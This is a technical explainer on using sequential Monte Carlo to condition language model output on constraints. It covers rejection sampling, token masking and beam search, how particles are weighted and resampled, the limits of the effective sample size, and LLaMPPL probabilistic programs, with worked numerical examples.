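# Sequential Monte Carlo for steering language models, and whether it makes their inference easier to inspect

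## Why conditioning a language model on a constraint is hard

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) is a family of algorithms for sampling from probability distributions that are too complicated to sample directly. The algorithms keep a population of partial samples, score them as they grow, copy the promising ones and drop the rest. Statisticians used them long before language models existed. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) proposed using SMC to make a model's output obey a rule, such as avoiding long words or filling the gaps in a template. The network's weights stay the same, and ordinary code in an outer loop around the network compares and discards the samples.

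When a language model's output comes from a search among alternatives, a person may not be able to see that search. The network might compare possible continuations in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, without writing any of them out. It might also write out a chain of thought, which may or may not match the computation behind the answer. In a sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) run, the alternatives are pieces of text and their scores are numbers in a program's memory, so a programmer can log all of them. How much the log explains is less obvious and depends on what the SMC loop computes.

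### The distribution to sample from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a full text x, written p(x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The unaltered model is called the base model.

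Now add a requirement. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, express it as a potential, Φ(x), a function that gives every text a non-negative score. Some potentials are plain tests with the values 1 and 0, such as a grammar check. Others are graded, such as a second language model's rating of a draft. Where there are several, their scores multiply. The target distribution is then

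g(x) = p(x) Φ(x) / Z

where Z, the normalizing constant, is the total of p(x) Φ(x) over all possible texts and makes the probabilities sum to one. In the vocabulary of Bayesian statistics the base model is the prior, the potential is the likelihood and g is the posterior. The formulation has lasted: *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) starts from the same product, with potentials that take only the values 0 and 1.

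With a yes/no potential, g is the base model's distribution with the forbidden texts removed and the probabilities of the remaining texts scaled up. Z is the probability that a text sampled from the base model satisfies the constraint.

Many other distributions also satisfy the constraint, including one that always returns the same valid text. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) argues for g because it changes the base model least. The paper proves that, of all distributions that never break the constraint, g has the smallest KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) from the base model. g also preserves the relative probabilities of valid texts. If the base model gives "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times the probability of the same sentence with "Africa" instead, and both sentences satisfy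 the constraint, the first is still exactly 100 times as likely under g. The filtering therefore preserves what the model has learned about potatoes, along with any mistakes that the potential does not catch.

### The sum over futures

Writing down g is easy. Drawing a text from it token by token is not, because the right probability for the next token depends on text that does not exist yet. Let Φ*(s) stand for the average potential that the completions of a partial text s earn when the base model writes them. The exact rule for the next token is

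g(token | s) = p(token | s) × Φ*(s + token) / Φ*(s)

For a yes/no constraint, Φ*(s) is the probability that the base model, continuing from s, ends with a valid text. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), a paper on grammar-constrained generation, likewise states that exact conditioning weights each candidate token by the model's probability of eventually producing a valid text after that token. Loula and colleagues note that the SMC literature calls Φ* the optimal twist function.

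Φ* is hard to compute because it averages over every possible completion. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example. Finding the probability that a text of T tokens ends in "love" requires adding up the probabilities of all such texts, and their number is roughly the vocabulary size raised to the power T. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that with a vocabulary of 32,000, there are more texts of up to twenty tokens than atoms in the observable universe.

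For some constraints, a shortcut avoids computing a large sum term by term. A fixed opening requires no extra computation, since the model can start from it. Older statistical models, which look back only a few words, also allow an exact answer for many constraints, because a short table of states holds all the relevant information about the preceding text. A modern network's next-token probabilities can depend on the entire preceding text, so no such table exists in general.

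Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that the exact probability of satisfying a constraint can be hard to compute, even for a constraint as simple as "the text has exactly L tokens". They construct a model that first writes a string of random bits, which they read as true/false values for the variables of a logical formula. If the values make the formula true, the text ends there; otherwise the model writes one more token. The probability that the text has the shorter length is then the fraction of assignments that make the formula true, so computing it exactly amounts to counting those assignments. This counting problem is #P-hard, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it. The same difficulty applies to requiring an exact syllable count and to filling a gap between two fixed passages.

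Kim and colleagues show that training a second network to sample from g directly, which would avoid the sum, cannot work in general. In their example, the base model writes a hard puzzle and then a proposed solution, and the constraint is that the solution is correct, which is quick to check. A network that matched g token by token would have to determine, once the puzzle was written, whether it had a solution. If it could do so efficiently, P would equal NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

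Both proofs use specially constructed models. They rule out a method that is exact and fast for every model and constraint, but they don't rule out good approximations on ordinary text, which are all that SMC offers.

### An example with two words

Suppose a base model writes two-word texts. The first word is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. A text that starts with A meets a certain yes/no constraint with probability 0.01, and a text that starts with B meets it with probability 0.9.

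| First word | Base model | Chance of meeting the constraint afterwards | Product | Share under the target | Share under token masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 91% | 10% |

Z is the sum of the two products, 0.099, so the base model meets the constraint about one time in ten. Dividing each product by Z gives the target distribution, in which 91% of texts begin with B, although the base model is nine times as likely to begin with A as with B. The third column gives the value of Φ* after each first word. With only two words, we can read these values off the table, but in a text of five hundred tokens, each would be a sum over possible continuations.

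### Four simpler methods

Rejection sampling doesn't require knowing Φ*. The base model writes a full text, which is kept if it satisfies the constraint and discarded otherwise. The accepted texts follow g exactly. Each one takes 1/Z attempts on average, which is about ten in the two-word example, nine of them beginning with A. Real constraints can be satisfied much less often. Kim and colleagues had Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, write passages of 30 tokens and accepted only those that contained the string "amazing". The acceptance rate was 0.0023, or one passage in 435. When they had a version of GPT-2 write a highly positive last sentence for a gloomy story, one attempt in 200 succeeded. Combining several such conditions can make Z so low that sampling never finishes in practice.

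Kim and colleagues tried asking for the word in the prompt and then filtering. The acceptance rate rose sharply, but the accepted passages were no longer a fair sample of g. They resembled one another more, and "amazing" was concentrated in the first few words, whereas under g it is spread fairly evenly along the passage. Training the model towards g before filtering worked better, raising acceptance to 0.416 with little distortion, but that training has to be repeated for each new constraint.

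Best-of-N limits computation by fixing the number of attempts. As *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes it, the method draws N full texts independently from the base model, scores each with a reward model (a network trained to rate outputs) and returns the highest scorer. With a yes/no constraint and ties broken at random, this is rejection sampling with a limit on attempts, so it fails if no text passes before the limit is reached. In the two-word example, ten draws leave a 35% chance of failure, and it takes 45 to bring that below 1%. Graded scores add another problem, because picking the maximum is not the same as sampling. As N grows, the method increasingly favours the highest-scoring texts, however improbable they are under the base model, and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* notes that for finite N the result need not approximate the target. A softer variant fixes the selection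 rule by choosing one of the N texts at random, with better odds for higher scores, but it still scores only complete texts. If the second line of a program contains a fatal error, best-of-N generates the other forty lines before detecting it. Loula and colleagues consider this wasted computation the main weakness of the approach.

Token masking instead applies the constraint at every step. Before each draw, a checker sets the probability of a token to zero if no valid text could follow it, and the program rescales the remaining probabilities. Most deployed systems use masking to produce well-formed JSON, a common data format. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, list the OpenAI API among them. Masking takes little compute, and every token it allows is valid given the text so far.

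The last column of the table shows the flaw in masking. Both A and B can still lead to a valid text, so the mask removes neither, and 90% of the output starts with A. After A, the mask allows only the second words that the base model would have written 1% of the time, so the result is valid but unlikely under the base model. Lew and colleagues give an example in English. They gave LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, the opening "The Fed says" and forbade words of more than five letters. Under masking, it produced "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and got stuck. The mask allowed "mortg" because it has five letters, but the natural completion, "mortgage", is too long. Conditioning on the whole constraint would have lowered the probability of "mortg", and of the words leading up to it, before the model reached the dead end.

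The distortion occurs even with a very simple model. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes a base model that writes five binary digits, each a fair coin flip, and a grammar that accepts 00000 and every string that begins with 1. There are 17 valid strings, so each should have probability 1/17. Masking allows either digit at the first step, but a string that starts with 0 can then only become 00000, so that string comes out half the time. On real grammars for database queries and bit-vector formulas, Özgü and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict, from the state of the grammar checker and the candidate token, whether the text would end up valid. Adding this prediction to the mask cut the KL divergence from the target to between a quarter and a fifth of what masking alone gave, so much of masking's error comes from not looking ahead.

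With masking, a model may also reach the token limit before its text satisfies the constraint. Dang and colleagues describe a model that keeps opening braces in a JSON object until the limit cuts it off. Each brace is legal because some longer text could close them all. For constraints that a finite-state machine can express, they also mask tokens that would leave too little room to finish, so every text closes in time. But the mask still only allows or forbids each token, and A is still allowed.

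One way to correct the distortion is to weight each masked text. Lew and colleagues record the share of probability that the mask did not remove at each step, then multiply the text's weight by the shares from every step. In the two-word example, the share is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B, so weighting changes masking's nine-to-one preference for A into the correct ten-to-one preference for B. An SMC run keeps such weights alongside its partial texts.

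Beam search keeps several partial texts at once. It extends each of them by every possible token, keeps the n most probable results and repeats. Combined with masking, it can escape some dead ends, because it may still have B as its second-ranked text when A fails. But beam search looks for the single most probable text, which can be very untypical. Suppose that only one second word is valid after A, while the 0.9 probability of a valid word after B is spread evenly over a hundred words. The valid text that begins with A has probability 0.009, and each valid text that begins with B has probability 0.0009. A beam wide enough to hold both first words returns the A text every time, although texts that begin with B make up ten elevenths of the valid probability.

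Length has the same effect on a larger scale, because the probability is split among many more long texts than short ones. With a wide beam, Lew and colleagues got the completion "no" after "The Fed says". LLaMA-7B gives that completion a log probability of −11.74, about one chance in 125,000, but no single longer completion is more probable. Translation researchers had met this problem years earlier. Stahlberg and Byrne devised an exact search for the most probable translation and ran it on 2,169 English sentences. For 51.8% of them, the result was an empty string instead of a German sentence. Beam search had been giving decent translations because it failed to find the optimum, and wider beams, which fail less often, gave shorter and worse ones. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) notes that the field named this the "beam search curse" and that many authors attributed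 it to a bias towards short sentences.

Those were small translation models, but a larger language model had the same problem. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, repeated the exact search on LLaMA-7B with 1,000 prompts and found that the most probable output was empty for 70.7% of them. Fine-tuning on instructions or chat lowered the figure to 16% in one version, Alpaca, and 7.7% in another, Guanaco, but the paper's explanation suggests that no amount of training removes the problem entirely. If a paper could have 2^100 equally good abstracts, each one has a tiny probability, so a stock bad answer that appears once in a trillion training examples is more probable than any of them. A perfectly trained model would reproduce these probabilities, so a search for the most probable text would always return the bad answer, even though sampling would almost never produce it.

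When Yoshida and colleagues fixed the length in advance, the most probable translations were nearly always fluent, as long as the length left room for a sentence. But a narrow beam search runs into the same dead ends as masking, and a wide one favours very short outputs. Lew and colleagues estimate that SMC steering takes about as much computation as beam search. It chooses which partial texts to keep at random, in proportion to their weights, so extra computation brings the output closer to g.

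## How particles are extended, weighted and resampled

The weights that correct masking in the two-word example come from importance sampling, a standard way to draw from one distribution by sampling another. The target g is hard to sample, so the program draws full texts from a proposal distribution q that is easy to sample, such as the base model with a mask. It then gives each text x the weight

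w(x) = p(x) Φ(x) / q(x)

The numerator is g(x) without the unknown constant Z, so the program can compute it for any finished text. Texts that q produces too often get low weights, and those it produces too rarely get high ones.

The average weight under q is the sum of q(x) w(x) over all texts x. The q's cancel, leaving the sum of p(x) Φ(x), which is Z. The mean weight of N sampled texts is therefore an unbiased estimate of Z, provided q can produce every text that g can. The estimate can be wrong in any one run, but it averages out to Z over many runs. To get a text that approximately follows g, the program picks one of the N texts with probability proportional to its weight. The approximation improves as N grows, and a proposal closer to g needs fewer texts. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) point out in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*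 that if q matched g exactly, every weight would equal Z.

### Weights for partial texts

Weighting only finished texts would have the same drawback as best-of-N, which completes a text before it detects an early mistake. To weight partial texts, the program needs a score for them, ψ(s), which is 1 for the empty text and equals Φ once the text is finished. Each new token then multiplies the particle's weight by

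incremental weight = [p(token | s) / q(token | s)] × [ψ(s + token) / ψ(s)]

Over a whole text, every intermediate ψ appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel and the product is p(x) Φ(x) / q(x) again. The choice of ψ affects which partial texts look promising, but not the final target.

Under masking, ψ is 1 for every partial text that the mask allows. Masking divides each allowed token's probability by the total probability of the allowed tokens, so p/q equals that total. For a text that starts with A, this total is 1 at the first word and 0.01 at the second.

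Multiplying weights in this way works badly for long texts because the variance of the resulting estimates generally grows exponentially with the number of steps (Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön, 2019). One particle ends up with nearly all the weight, so the run amounts to a single sample. In an example from their tutorial, *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo*, this took only six steps with five particles on a simulated series of numbers.

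Resampling prevents this by replacing low-weight particles with copies of high-weight ones. Naesseth and colleagues compared ten-particle runs with and without resampling by their average log score per step under the target. As the series grew from 10 steps to 40, the score fell from −2.76 to −9.86 without resampling, but only from −2.47 to −2.77 with it.

### The loop

The program starts with N empty texts of equal weight and repeats three steps:

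1. Extend: for each unfinished particle, draw a token from the proposal and append it.
2. Reweight: multiply the particle's weight by the incremental weight. A particle that breaks a yes/no constraint gets weight zero.
3. Resample, if the weights have become too uneven: draw N particles from the current N, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Then make all the weights equal.

When every text has ended, the program returns the weighted population or draws one text from it.

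The program can also estimate Z. Just before each resampling, and again at the end, it takes the mean of the weights the particles have accumulated since the previous resampling. It then multiplies these means together. Zhao and colleagues show that the resulting estimate is unbiased whatever scores the program uses for partial texts.

To decide when the weights are too uneven, most programs use the effective sample size (ESS):

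ESS = (w₁ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + … + w_N²)

The effective sample size (ESS) of N particles equals N when all the weights are equal and 1 when one particle has all the weight. A common rule, according to the statistics text *ABC Samplers* (2018), is to resample when the ESS falls below N/2. Resampling at every step would discard some particles even when the weights differ only slightly, which adds randomness and leaves fewer distinct texts.

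### From tracking to text

Particle filters, the first SMC methods, date from the early 1990s. Naesseth and colleagues credit them to Gordon and colleagues, Stewart and McCarty, and Kitagawa. The filters estimated a hidden, changing state from measurements that arrived one at a time, such as the position of a moving object from noisy sensor readings. Each particle was one possible history of the state, and each new measurement changed the particles' weights. In text generation, the partial text replaces the history, and the potential replaces the measurements.

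Lew and colleagues describe the language-model version using the Feynman-Kac formulae from a 2004 book by Pierre Del Moral. Their "Feynman-Kac Transformer model" consists of a starting string, a rule for extending the string at each step, and a non-negative potential that scores each extension. The target is the distribution generated by the extension rule, reweighted by the product of the potentials.

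Several such models can have the same target. For example, to limit word length, the rule can draw tokens from the base model, with a potential of 1 if the word is within the limit and 0 if it isn't. The rule can also draw only from the tokens that a mask allows, with a potential equal to the share of the base model's probability on those tokens, which corrects the distortion from masking. The two versions converge on the same distribution but may need different numbers of particles, and Lew and colleagues advise choosing the one whose potentials vary less. They tested this on text that had to be probable under two prompts at once. Proposing tokens using both prompts together was more accurate than proposing from one and reweighting by the other.

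Before large language models, Lin and Eisner used particle methods to label text (*Neural Particle Smoothing for Sampling from Conditional Sequence Models*, 2018). Their tasks included marking the stressed syllables of English words, finding names in Chinese social media posts and separating two or more strings whose characters or words had been mixed together. Looking ahead matters in the last task because attaching an "o" to a string that ends in "gh" makes sense only if an "s" and a "t" are coming soon, to make "ghost".

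An ordinary particle filter weights a partial labelling by its score so far. Lin and Eisner warn that this favours labellings that collect most of their score early, so they trained a second network to read the input from right to left and summarise the part still to come. On one task, the sampler with this network was about as accurate as the ordinary filter with four times as many particles. On the stress and unmixing tasks, resampling made the ordinary filter perform almost as well as the look-ahead sampler. It did not improve the look-ahead sampler, probably because that sampler's weights were already fairly even. Beam search did worse on three of the four datasets, and widening the beam hardly helped. Lin and Eisner's network could look ahead because the whole input existed before labelling began, whereas a language model writing new text has no later tokens to read.

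### Ten particles and two words

Suppose a program runs ten particles on the two-word example, where 91% of the target's probability lies on texts that start with B. It uses masking as the proposal, and nine particles draw A while one draws B. After the second word, each A text has weight 0.01 and the B text has weight 0.9. The weights sum to 0.99, so the estimate of Z is their average, 0.099, which is the exact value. The ESS is 0.99² / (9 × 0.01² + 0.9²), or about 1.2. This is well below the threshold of 5, so the program resamples, and on average about nine of the ten new particles are copies of the B text.

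The number of B's varies from run to run:

| Particles that start with B | Chance of such a run | Estimate of Z | ESS | Share of weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0.010 | 10 | 0% |
| 1 | 39% | 0.099 | 1.2 | 91% |
| 2 | 19% | 0.188 | 2.2 | 96% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.277 | 3.2 | 97% |

With probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35%, no particle draws B. All ten weights are then 0.01 and the ESS is 10, the maximum, although the run has missed 91% of the target. Resampling can't help, because it only copies texts that are already in the population. A log of this run would show ten valid texts with equal weights and no sign of a problem. The estimate of Z is ten times too low, but only someone who already knew Z would notice.

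The ESS doesn't reveal the problem because it depends only on the weights of the particles that the program drew. According to *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020), it approximates N/ρ, where ρ is one plus the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the target is from the proposal. In the two-word example ρ is about 8.3, so ten particles should have an ESS of about 1.2. The run without a B gives 10 because the program estimates ρ from the same ten weights, none of which is large. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) re-derived the standard formula in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* and found that it depends on so many assumptions and approximations that it is hard to defend even as a reasonable approximation. A low ESS is still a useful warning, but a high one shows only that the weights are even, which can happen because the proposal is good or because every particle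 missed the same thing.

The example also shows the limits of an unbiased estimate. Some runs estimate Z at 0.010 and others at 0.188 or more, and over many runs the estimates average 0.099. But if a user draws one text from each run, about 61% of the texts start with B, instead of 91%. Adding particles helps quickly here because B has a 10% chance under the proposal. With a hundred particles, the chance of drawing no B is about one in 38,000. If B had a one-in-a-million chance, even a hundred thousand particles would usually miss it.

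Masking also makes the failure harder to see. If the ten particles draw both words from the unmasked base model and the program tests them at the end, the chance that all ten fail is again about 35%. When they do, every weight is zero, so the program can report that it found nothing. With masking, the program instead returns a valid text that starts with A.

### Which particles to copy

The simplest resampling method, multinomial resampling, makes N independent draws, so the number of copies of each particle varies more than it needs to. With ten particles, one that has 30% of the weight should get three copies on average, but independent draws leave it with none about 3% of the time. Systematic resampling avoids this by laying the weights end to end on a line and picking the particles at ten evenly spaced points, all shifted by the same random amount. The same particle then gets exactly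 three copies. *A review of sequential Monte Carlo methods for real-time disease modeling* (2024) reports that systematic resampling and two similar schemes, stratified and residual resampling, have generally performed better than independent draws in practice.

All of these methods copy particles. If the model gives one continuation most of the probability for the next few tokens, identical particles will stay identical for some time, and a population of ten may contain only two or three different texts. Lew and colleagues use a method without replacement that works more like beam search. Each unfinished particle first produces K clones, which share its weight and draw their next tokens independently. The program then cuts the larger population back to N without choosing any candidate twice, though some may still be identical because two clones can draw the same token.

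Lew and colleagues choose which N candidates to keep by adapting a procedure that Fearnhead and Clifford published in 2003. Always keeping the N best would turn the method into beam search and bias the estimate of Z. For example, if four candidates have weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and two can stay, the procedure finds a number c such that the values c × weight, with any value above 1 counted as 1, add up to 2. Here c is 2.5. The first candidate's value is 1.5, so it is certain to stay, and it keeps its weight of 0.6. The other three have values of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which are their chances of getting the second place. The one that gets it receives their total weight, 0.4. A candidate with weight 0.1 has a one in four chance of surviving with weight 0.4, so its expected weight is still 0.1, which keeps the estimate of Z unbiased. Ordinary resampling would give both places to the first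 candidate 36% of the time.

### How long a step should be

A step can be longer than one token. In the "The Fed says" example, where words could have at most five letters, "mortg" looked acceptable until the model had to continue it. A program that resamples after every token compares texts that are partway through a word with texts that have just finished one, and the weights don't yet reflect mistakes in the unfinished words. Resampling after every word avoids this. In computer code, a line may be a better unit, since half a line often can't be tested. The weight for a longer step is still the product of the incremental weights of its tokens. But longer steps let the weights become more uneven before the program can resample, and a particle that goes wrong on the first token of a line continues to the end of that line.

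Lew and colleagues use steps of varying length to fill gaps in a template such as "To tell the truth, every[BLANK] he[BLANK] to[BLANK] another[BLANK]." In one step, a particle fills one gap and appends the next fixed fragment. Before every token, including the first, the program tosses a fair coin to decide whether to continue the filling, so the chance that a filling has n tokens is 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. The weight includes a factor of 2ⁿ⁺¹ to cancel the resulting preference for short fillings. It also includes the probability that the base model assigns to the next fragment after the filling, so particles whose fillings lead naturally into the fixed text get more copies.

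### Shared ancestors and shared prefixes

Repeated resampling makes the openings of the texts less varied, and the ESS doesn't measure this loss. Each time the program copies some particles and drops others, fewer of the early texts have descendants. After enough rounds, all the final texts share one ancestor and have the same opening, which statisticians call path degeneracy. Naesseth and colleagues show a run of five particles that all descend from a single particle at the first step. They report that for many tracking problems, the average number of steps back to the common ancestor grows no faster than N log N, where N is the number of particles. Doubling N therefore only slightly more than doubles the stretch of recent history in which particles can differ.

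In tracking, this often does little harm because the current position matters more than where the object was an hour ago, but a text usually depends on its opening throughout. Naesseth and colleagues varied how strongly each measurement in a simulated series depended on earlier states, using 20 particles and 100 steps. The estimate of Z was accurate when the dependence was modest, but when the dependence was strong, the estimate varied much more and its logarithm tended to be too low. The texts from one SMC run are also not independent samples, so a user who wants ten varied stories may do better to run the program ten times and take one story from each.

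The blog post *Steering Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* demonstrates the simplest version of the method. Its author used a small model trained on children's stories, scored the sadness of each partial text with a network, and resampled after every token. Given the prompt "When the prince came home, he saw", the unsteered model wrote about a bag of jewellery, while the steered model wrote about a sad family and a lost treasure box. The author cautions that keeping outputs diverse in practice takes more sophisticated techniques, including resampling less often.

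Shared openings do save computation. To produce a new token, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) uses stored numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. These numbers depend only on the text up to that token, so two particles with the same opening can use the same set. Lew and colleagues' library, LLaMPPL, stores the particles' texts in a tree that branches where they differ. Each node holds the keys, values and next-token probabilities for its token, so the library runs the network only on tokens not yet in the tree. If the program drops a particle and another later reaches the same text, it can reuse the stored results.

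### Drafting with a small model

The loop can also speed up unconstrained generation, where the target is a large model's distribution. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Emara, Barba da Costa and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model as the proposal and the large model to compute the weights. The small model extends each of N particles by K tokens. The large model scores all these tokens in a single pass, and the program multiplies each particle's weight by the ratio of the large model's probability for its new tokens to the small model's. The large model also adds one token to every particle. The program resamples if the ESS is below a threshold. At the end, it draws one text according to the final weights.

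Speculative decoding, the established alternative, also has a small model draft several tokens for a large one to check. It accepts or rejects the tokens one by one and discards everything after the first rejection. Its output follows the large model's distribution exactly, but its speed depends on how closely the two models' predictions match. The SMC version never discards part of a draft, so each round produces the same number of tokens per particle, and a mismatch between the models reduces accuracy instead of speed.

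Running several particles adds little time because a graphics processor generating text one token at a time spends most of its time loading the model's weights from memory, leaving most of its arithmetic capacity unused. A single load can serve many particles. Once the particles and draft tokens fill the spare capacity, each additional particle slows the run. Resampling also adds little time, since the program copies pointers to the stored keys and values instead of the data itself. With eight particles and drafts of 16 tokens, sharing prefixes cut the memory for keys and values by 72.3%.

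Emara and colleagues measured 342 tokens per second on four H100 processors, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model drafting for a 70-billion-parameter one. This was 5.2 times the speed of ordinary generation and 2.36 times that of an optimised form of speculative decoding. They measured accuracy on smaller models with a single processor. The table covers a 1-billion-parameter Llama model drafting for an 8-billion-parameter one on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH500), instruction-following (AlpacaEval) and data-science code (DS1000). Each cell shows the score, then tokens per second.

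| Benchmark | Speculative decoding | Fastest SMC setting within 3 points | Fastest SMC setting within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78; 250 | 81; 290 | 72; 380 |
| MATH500 | 52; 250 | 53; 380 | 53; 380 |
| AlpacaEval | 89; 190 | 88; 270 | 84; 350 |
| DS1000 | 26.5; 150 | 26.5; 379 | 23.2; 503 |

The paper's summary gives the method's accuracy as within 3% of the large model's, but that figure applies to settings chosen to stay close. Across all the speed and accuracy trade-offs that the paper plots, the gap reaches 15%. At similar accuracy, the speedup over speculative decoding ranges from 1.16 times on GSM8K to 2.53 times on DS1000. With Qwen models it ranges from 1.2 to just over 2 times, but the SMC version used a larger drafting model than speculative decoding did, because each method worked best with a different one.

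The SMC version's speed advantage grows when the models disagree more often. When Emara and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, which makes the output more random, speculative decoding with the Llama pair slowed from 222 to 158 tokens per second, while the SMC version slowed only from 340 to 312. Averaged over temperatures, the negative log probability of the SMC version's texts under the large model was about 5% higher than that of texts from exact sampling.

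Longer drafts save time but make the weights less even. In a simplified model where tokens are independent, each drafted token shrinks the effective sample size by the same factor. If one token leaves 90% of it, 16 tokens leave about 19%. Real tokens depend on one another, so Emara and colleagues expect the actual decline to be different and probably slower. Their error bounds cover a single round, and they rely on the benchmark scores for errors that build up over a whole text.

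## Constraints written as probabilistic programs

To run the SMC loop on a new constraint, a programmer needs a rule for extending each text and a formula for its weight. Someone who derives the formula by hand can easily leave out a factor, and the run will then sample from the wrong distribution without an error message. LLaMPPL, the library that Lew and colleagues released with their method, computes the weights from a short Python class.

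The class is a probabilistic program, meaning that it makes random draws as it runs and contains statements that give some runs more weight than others. Together, the draws and statements define a probability for every possible result. The programmer only has to describe this distribution, and a general algorithm, here SMC, samples from it. Other 2023 tools for scripting language models, such as LMQL, Guidance and Outlines, could also restrict the output. But Lew and colleagues point out that the ones that enforced hard constraints did so by masking tokens, which LMQL combined with beam search, and could not sample from the target distribution.

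### What the commands do

A LLaMPPL class holds the text so far and a method called `step`, which extends it by a token, a word, a line or any other unit. The library makes one copy of the class for each particle and calls `step` on every unfinished copy in each round of the SMC loop. A particle can also hold variables, such as a word count or a remaining budget, and resampling copies these along with the text. Inside `step`, the programmer uses a few special commands:

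| Command | What happens to the text | What happens to the weight |
|---|---|---|
| `sample(distribution)` | The program draws a value, usually the next token | No change |
| `sample(distribution, proposal)` | The program draws the value from the proposal instead | Multiply by the value's probability under the distribution, divided by its probability under the proposal |
| `observe(distribution, value)` | The programmer fixes the value, so there is no draw | Multiply by the value's probability under the distribution |
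| `condition(test)` | No change | Multiply by 1 if the test is true and by 0 if it is false |
| `finish()` | The text ends | No change |

The target probability of a text is proportional to the chance that repeated calls to `step` produce it, multiplied by the average weight of the runs that produce it.

The `observe` command also handles token masking. A program can observe that the next token belongs to an allowed set, which multiplies the weight by the total probability of that set and restricts the next draw to it. This weight update is the correction that masking required in the two-word example, and `observe` applies it automatically. A program can also use `sample` to draw a yes or no for whether the next token belongs to a set. If the set contains the full stop, the question mark and the exclamation mark, the sentence ends as often as it would under the base model.

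*Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a program that forbids the letter "e" after the prompt "The weather today is expected to be". The sample output from five particles includes "sunny and cool" and two forecasts that begin "34° (81°F) in Chicago". None of the five contains an "e". However, 34°C is 93°F, not 81°F, and the program doesn't check whether temperatures are converted correctly.

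### A program and two particles

One of Grand and colleagues' examples asks for a sentence with "Glasgow" as its fourth word. A simplified program for this, with a limit of eight words added, could look like this:

```
text = ""

step 1:
    repeat three times:
        append sample(next word)
    observe(next word, "Glasgow") and append it

step 2:
    repeat until the sentence ends:
        append sample(next word)
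    condition(text has at most eight words)
    finish()
```

Here "next word" stands for the base model's distribution over the next word, given the text so far. Suppose the model gives "Glasgow" a probability of 0.02 after "The students at" and 0.00001 after "The big brown". Two particles might then develop as follows:

| After | Particle 1 | Weight | Particle 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
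| Three draws | The students at | 1 | The big brown | 1 |
| `observe` | The students at Glasgow | 0.02 | The big brown Glasgow | 0.00001 |
| Resampling | The students at Glasgow | 1 | The students at Glasgow | 1 |
| Further draws | … went on strike. | 1 | … were told that the library would close. | 1 |
| `condition` | 7 words | 1 | 11 words | 0 |

The draws don't change the weights because they come from the base model. After `observe`, the first particle has nearly all the weight, so there is a 99.9% chance that resampling replaces both particles with copies of it. The copies then continue independently, and only one stays within the limit. The estimate of Z is the mean weight before resampling, 0.010, times the mean weight at the end, 0.5, or 0.005. With two particles, this is a very rough estimate of how often the base model would meet both requirements unaided.

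If the programmer had appended "Glasgow" with an ordinary string operation instead of `observe`, both weights would have stayed at 1. Every sentence would still have had "Glasgow" as its fourth word, but the target would no longer have favoured openings that make the word likely. "The big brown Glasgow" would have survived as often as "The students at Glasgow".

### Why programs with the same target differ in cost

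Instead of observing "Glasgow", a program could draw the fourth word freely and then apply the condition that it is "Glasgow". After "The students at", 2% of draws get weight 1 and the rest get weight 0. The average weight is 0.02, as with `observe`, so the target is the same. But if two particles have both reached "The students at", there is a 96% chance that both get weight 0 and are lost, whereas `observe` keeps both. In general, the average weight for each text determines the target, but the run needs more particles when the weights are more spread out.

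The optional proposal in `sample` is meant to reduce this spread. It can use any heuristic for the task, because the library corrects the weights for it. Lew and colleagues suggest drawing tokens from a model whose prompt describes the task in plain language, so that SMC only has to correct that model's mistakes. They also consider a proposal that writes a chain of thought before choosing each token. Computing the weight would then require the token's probability summed over every chain of thought that could have led to it. That sum is intractable, so the program would need an unbiased estimate of it.

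### Filling gaps and combining prompts

The gap-filling method from the previous section fits the same scheme, because the program samples a filling and observes the next fixed fragment. Without the factor of 2ⁿ⁺¹ that corrects for the coin tosses, a five-token filling would count for a sixteenth as much as it should relative to a one-token filling. Lew and colleagues note that a user who wants short fillings can leave the factor out. Removing this one term from the weight changes the program's target.

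Prompt intersection aims for text that is probable under two prompts. The program samples each token under one prompt and observes the same token under the other, so the target is proportional to the product of the whole text's probabilities under the two prompts. The more efficient version mentioned earlier multiplies the two next-token distributions, rescales the products to sum to one and draws from the result. It then multiplies the weight by the sum of the products before rescaling, which is larger when both prompts give the same tokens high probability.

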